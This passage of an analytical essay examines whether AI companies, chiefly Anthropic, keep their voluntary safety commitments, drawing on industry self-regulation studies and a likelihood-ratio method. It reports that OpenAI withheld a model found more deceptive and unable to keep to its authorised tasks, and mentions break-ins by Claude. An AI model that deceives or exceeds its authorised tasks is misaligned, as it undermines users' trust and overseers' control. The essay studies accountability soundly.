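A few days before the filing, Amodei had given a very different impression of the company's willingness to bear costs, in a dispute over a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises this response. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered two days later, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Each of them gave a list of nine things Anthropic had done.

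Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list. The first four items concern speed and scale: an in-house team designing chips, $500 billion in deals for computing power, Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and massive spending on computing to accelerate AI research. The next two are the removal of the pause pledge and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. The last three concern what Anthropic told other people: its letter to Congress about the break-ins by Claude, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

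Amodei's list begins with the company's support for California's safety law when AI regulation was unpopular. It also includes strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, policy proposals, the dispute with the Pentagon, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, long public reports on its models, and the contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said rivals sometimes use the biological safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. He called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business, defended the next two as necessary for flexibility, and took responsibility for the last three, which the company could have handled better.

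Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's, but nobody has a common measure for comparing a biological filter with a team of chip designers. Each man chose his own examples, and both lists can be accurate, since a company can spend heavily on safeguards while racing as fast as it can. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

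Amodei's list is also a weak test of commitments because it mostly covers things Anthropic chose to do, with few promises that it kept when doing so hurt its business. Giving away stock may be generous, but it doesn't show how the company behaves when a rule it has published gets in the way of a launch. Amodei's reply about ordinary business also supports Calvin more than he probably intended, because spending hundreds of billions on computing, though ordinary for a frontier company, makes a later pause hard to afford.

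Amodei's November essay bears on two of Calvin's complaints. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, which is quite different from the leaked draft. He also wrote in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If a company can improve the industry without leading it, falling behind during a pause would harm safety less than Anthropic suggested when it withdrew its pause pledge.

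### The Pentagon dispute and two withheld models

Commercial pressure explains the dispute with the Pentagon less well than it explains anything else on Amodei's list. Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to give up Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

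Anthropic told investors that the fight could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status, particularly if disputes like this one drew attention to it. The company could probably have ended the dispute at any point by giving way, but it held out for months.

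Anthropic may also have gained from the refusal, since some customers and recruits may have admired it. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, takes a cynical view of the company's sense of mission, arguing that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. The belief Thompson describes resembles Bishop Lawrence's view of godliness and riches. But unlike Lawrence, Amodei admits a conflict, writing of "a real tension" between staying ahead and slowing the field down. Anthropic also chose to keep a limit rather than a customer when the Pentagon forced the choice.

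The delayed release of Mythos is closer to what the pause pledge was about. Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but shared them only with a few partners in cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready and it made the models generally available. He thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his dates are right, Anthropic started holding back a model in the same month it stopped promising to do so. At least on this occasion, it still acted roughly as the old pledge required.

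Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

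This was a real decision not to launch, and it counts against the idea that OpenAI's internal standards are only for show. It is less clear that safety and profit conflicted. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about its customers might have withheld it too. A better test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers would love if only other people had reason to fear it.

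### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

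On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

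The company also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own trial is at most about a quarter as long.

The pause pledge had been gone for nine months, so the company wasn't keeping it when it delayed training. Amodei describes the standard for training the next model as one the company "recently decided" to require. The remaining duties to delay in Anthropic's policy apply only in certain situations involving competitors, and he doesn't cite them in his announcement. Still, the decision is very similar in form to what the old pledge required, since the company judged that its protections weren't good enough for the next model and put off training until they were.

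One sceptical explanation is that little really stopped. Archimedes, also commenting on LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the next weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose such a public deception. Records of how the company used its chips in November and December would settle this, and the outside evaluators now working there might be able to see them. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, unless they return to their old teams in the spring.

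Alternatively, the delay may have been part of a plan to win the AI race. The day before the announcement, CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed and doubts that the company will have even a month's lead. If that description is accurate, the delay shows that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, but they may still have raced just as hard until then.

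Competition may also have eased. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic worries less about Chinese companies than it used to, and adds that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn because of its own safety problems. In the two-company table, a company loses much less by waiting if its rival waits too. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects new rules can gain from being seen to act before they are introduced.

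### When the market rewards caution

The shares opened about 7 per cent higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45, so shareholders were compensated on paper for the delay the day they learned of it.

One day's share price is poor evidence of what investors thought about six weeks of training. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some investors may have bought shares because of the breakthrough. Others may have concluded that a model that needed so much extra protection must be very powerful.

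Even without the rise, the direct financial cost was probably small. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so losing all revenue for six weeks would have cost it just under $8 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The risk was to the company's competitive position, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

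A decision is costly, in the sense used here, if the people making it expected to lose something by it, whatever happened afterwards. A shopkeeper who returns a lost wallet and unexpectedly gets a reward has still been honest, but returning it proves much less if the shopkeeper knew about the reward. It would help to know what Anthropic's executives expected the shares to do, and whether they made the decision before the listing, when they were risking the largest share sale in history, or after it, when they already had the money.

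When Amodei first called for a slower industry in September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but he didn't think the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order usually benefits the leader more than its rivals. However, a leader that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Anthropic slowed down and gave its rivals that chance, unless it knew that they were slowing down too.

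None of this fits Bellah's claim about success very neatly. Anthropic was rich when it withdrew the pledge and richer when it delayed the model, so wealth alone predicts neither decision. The pledge could have forced the company to stop at a time it hadn't chosen, whereas it chose to delay Mythos and the new model. Competition probably explains this preference for controlling the timing better than greed does. An executive who fears falling behind may be quite willing to give up six weeks of a lead, but will want to decide when to pause and when to resume.

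Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is broader than the old pledge, but it has no threshold or test, and it depends on the people running the company changing their minds. January will be a smaller but more definite test. If the security and alignment work isn't finished by then, Anthropic will have to extend the delay when investors expect training to resume and rivals may already have restarted theirs.

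## Weighing the evidence and the risk of error

Researchers have measured how voluntary promises fared in some industries. Their findings suggest a starting estimate of how likely it is that a company's commitment has decayed, which evidence about that company can then raise or lower.

### Promises in other industries

The best-studied case is the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the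 programme, but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared members' yearly improvement with that of non-members. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business and improved more slowly.

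The slower improvement is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. That method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the study is fairly good reason to doubt that Responsible Care helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A typical member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't cause it. Similarly, if an AI company's safeguards have improved since it published a framework, they might have improved anyway.

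The threat of expulsion may discourage the more polluting companies from joining trade association programmes. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four such programmes, which used data on more than 4,000 companies. The programmes that did not attract the more polluting companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. But with only four programmes, another difference between them could explain the pattern, and the finding concerns which companies joined rather than how they behaved afterwards.

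Outside certification has a mixed record. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the chemical industry had responded to the study by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members, and that this seemed to have helped. Certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Results were better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities reduced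 their emissions more than uncertified ones.

One likely weakness of certification is that companies usually choose and pay their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors. Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just inside it. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

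False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem lay more in the old arrangement than in the auditors. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody knows which change mattered most. The reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant.

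A promise that one company makes about itself is a closer parallel to a safety commitment than an industry code is. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting their carbon emissions by 2020. They found that 633 firms met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 never disclosed the outcome. Some of the 320 had moved on to more ambitious targets for later years, while others seem to have quietly dropped theirs. Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the undisclosed result from a firm's emissions, 63 per cent of the targets would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 firms, or 28 per cent, missed their targets, including the 88 known to have done so.

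### How far these cases apply to AI

None of this evidence gives a failure rate for AI companies. King and Lenox had yearly measurements from thousands of plants, whereas only a few companies lead AI development, and no public register records how dangerous their practices are. The motives differ too. Chemical companies adopted a shared code largely because the public blamed all of them for one company's accident. AI companies mostly write their own frameworks under well-known names, so each has more to lose if people catch it breaking its commitments.

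The cases are more useful as a guide to when promises are kept. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. Few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the federal regulator could punish a plant that the industry body reported. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

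AI companies also face much weaker regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California's law has since changed this, though apparently not for voluntary policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still concluded that no mechanism existed to confirm companies' safety claims with confidence.

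The METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic are an improvement, but their position is still closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

### Combining the findings

A judgement should consider one commitment at a time, based on its wording at each date, and whether decay or ordinary revision better fits the findings.

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation favours one explanation over the other:

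likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the commitment has decayed / chance of the observation if the company has ordinarily revised it

A ratio above 1 favours decay, and a ratio below 1 favours ordinary revision. If the ratio is 1, the observation is equally likely under both explanations and supports neither. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Observation | Chance if decayed | Chance if ordinarily revised | Ratio | Probability of decay so far |
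|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | – | 30% |
| The company weakened a clause | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| It missed a deadline and didn't report it | 20% | 5% | 4 | 72% |
| It accepted a costly delay that honoured the commitment's purpose | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 44% |

The starting estimate is close to the share of firms that probably missed their emissions targets. This gives it only slight support, since a company can try hard and still miss a target. To combine the ratios, one first turns the estimate into odds, by dividing the chance of decay by the chance of ordinary revision, and then multiplies:

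(0.30 / 0.70) × 1.5 × 4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.77

Odds of 0.77 correspond to a probability of 0.77 / 1.77, or about 44 per cent. The order of the observations doesn't affect the result, but leaving one out does. A critic who didn't know about the delay would have reached 72 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on how strongly the delay counts as evidence. The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that its managers may have expected to lose very little by the delay of November 2026. If so, a company with a decayed commitment might also have waited, and the ratio should be closer to 1. At a ratio of 0.8, the probability of decay rises to 67 per cent. If the managers expected a severe loss and the ratio is 0.1, it falls to about 20 per cent. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 44 per cent, and it shows that the next step is to investigate what the managers believed when they decided.

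Multiplying the ratios assumes that each observation is separate evidence. If two newspapers report the same missed deadline and someone counts it twice, the probability rises from 44 to 76 per cent, although nothing new has happened. Other links between observations are harder to notice. Suppose the weakened clause had set the deadline, and the company loosened the clause after missing it. A company might well do that under either explanation, so the weakened clause adds little once the missed deadline is counted. With a ratio of 1 for the clause, the result is 34 per cent.

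The calculation also leaves out other explanations. Some commitments may never have had any force, as decoupling theory predicts, in which case they have neither decayed nor undergone ordinary revision. Including that possibility would mean giving it a share of the starting estimate and asking how well it predicts each observation.

Whether a 44 per cent probability of decay is high enough to act on depends on the action. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed case of decay does harm M, acting makes sense when the probability is above F / (F + M). A newspaper that considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed story should keep investigating until the probability reaches 75 per cent. A regulator might consider a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary request for documents. It should then send the request at anything above 10 per cent, so 44 per cent is enough.

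The arithmetic can't correct bad judgements about the ratios, and few people could defend choosing a ratio of 3 over one of 4. The arithmetic is still worth doing, because two people who disagree can use it to find out which observation they weigh differently. They should write down the ratios before multiplying, or they will be tempted to adjust them until the answer looks right.

### Where the judgement goes wrong

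Companies that publish more expose more of their lapses. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters, and a critic who counts known failures will rank it below a company that never checked. Similarly, the press covered only three of the 88 firms that Jiang and colleagues recorded as missing their carbon targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier because they recorded their emissions more carefully.

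How a lapse became known therefore matters. The missed deadline in the example counted for so much because the company had kept quiet about it. If it had reported the lapse promptly, the ratio might have been about 1, and the final probability would have been 16 per cent instead of 44.

Nobody can show that a vague promise has been broken. Responsible Care's pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have complied by using less office paper. The White House commitments of 2023 were similarly vague. Wang and colleagues note that the first version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Read literally, it might never have applied to a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader. Two months later the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

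If nobody has caught a company breaking a vague promise like that, the likelihood ratio is 1. The vagueness itself may still be evidence if an earlier version was precise, because then somebody chose to make it vague.

A clean record also has a likelihood ratio of about 1 if the commitment has never reached a binding moment. The emissions targets came due in 2020, but a promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous has no fixed date. A company can postpone the binding moment by raising the threshold for what counts as too dangerous, so after a long quiet period it is worth checking whether the threshold has changed.

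Critics and companies both choose their examples, as Calvin and Amodei did in their lists. Industry leaflets have the same problem. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, but a reader can't tell from this whether other companies did better.

Campaigners' totals need the same care. Howe (2015) reports in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation* that the RSPB, a British conservation charity, reviewed more than 150 voluntary environmental schemes and found that over 80 per cent performed poorly on at least one measure. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it is easy to do badly on at least one measure. If a scheme had a 42 per cent chance of doing badly on each of three unrelated measures, it would have about an 80 per cent chance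 of doing badly on at least one.

The best protection against selective evidence is to choose which cases to examine before looking at their outcomes. One could take every model a company launched in the past two years, or every dated promise that fell due in 2026, and record what happened each time. Where nobody outside the company knows, the entry should be "unknown", so that neither side fills the gap with the account it prefers.

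Finally, a company may keep the clauses that outsiders can see and neglect the hidden ones. In Gujarat, the paperwork made the air and water look cleaner than they were, and only the rechecks revealed the difference.

A few surprise checks can do a lot here. Suppose a company is breaking six of its twenty hidden clauses, and an independent reviewer draws five of the twenty at random and asks for the records. The chance that all five happen to be clauses the company has kept is

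(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.13

so the reviewer has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, provided the records are genuine. A company that let somebody else pick the five would be offering much better evidence than one that picked them itself.

Results just inside a limit also deserve a second look, since false readings in Gujarat tended to fall there. Grok 4.1 Thinking's honesty score and Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had accelerated its research were both just inside a limit. Honest measurements sometimes fall there too, and two results from different companies are too few to show a pattern. Fifty such results would be hard to explain as honest measurement.

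### A checklist for one commitment

These observations most favour decay:

- At a binding moment, the company went ahead without the protections that the commitment required.
- It missed a deadline or skipped a required test, and outsiders learned of this from somebody else.
- Managers found a new exception at one launch after another.
- The company removed a clause shortly before it would have delayed a launch, and nothing in the new text would delay the same launch.
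- It ended outsiders' access soon after an unwelcome finding.

These most favour ordinary revision:

- The new wording would have stopped every launch that the old wording was meant to stop.
- Records from before the change show the fault that the company says it was correcting.
- Since the change, the company has accepted a loss that its managers expected to be serious, for the reason the commitment gives.
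- Somebody with nothing to gain from a launch could have refused the change and approved it.
- A reviewer whom the company didn't choose checked hidden clauses at random and found that it had kept them.

These settle nothing by themselves:

- The text has stayed the same.
- The company has a clean record but has never reached a binding moment.
- More clauses became weaker than stronger, even if a sign test finds the difference significant.
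- The company reported a lapse of its own. What it did next is better evidence.
- Its safeguards have improved, but so have those of companies that promised nothing.
- Its executives speak about the danger with obvious sincerity.
- No employee has complained in public, and nobody outside knows what employees have signed.
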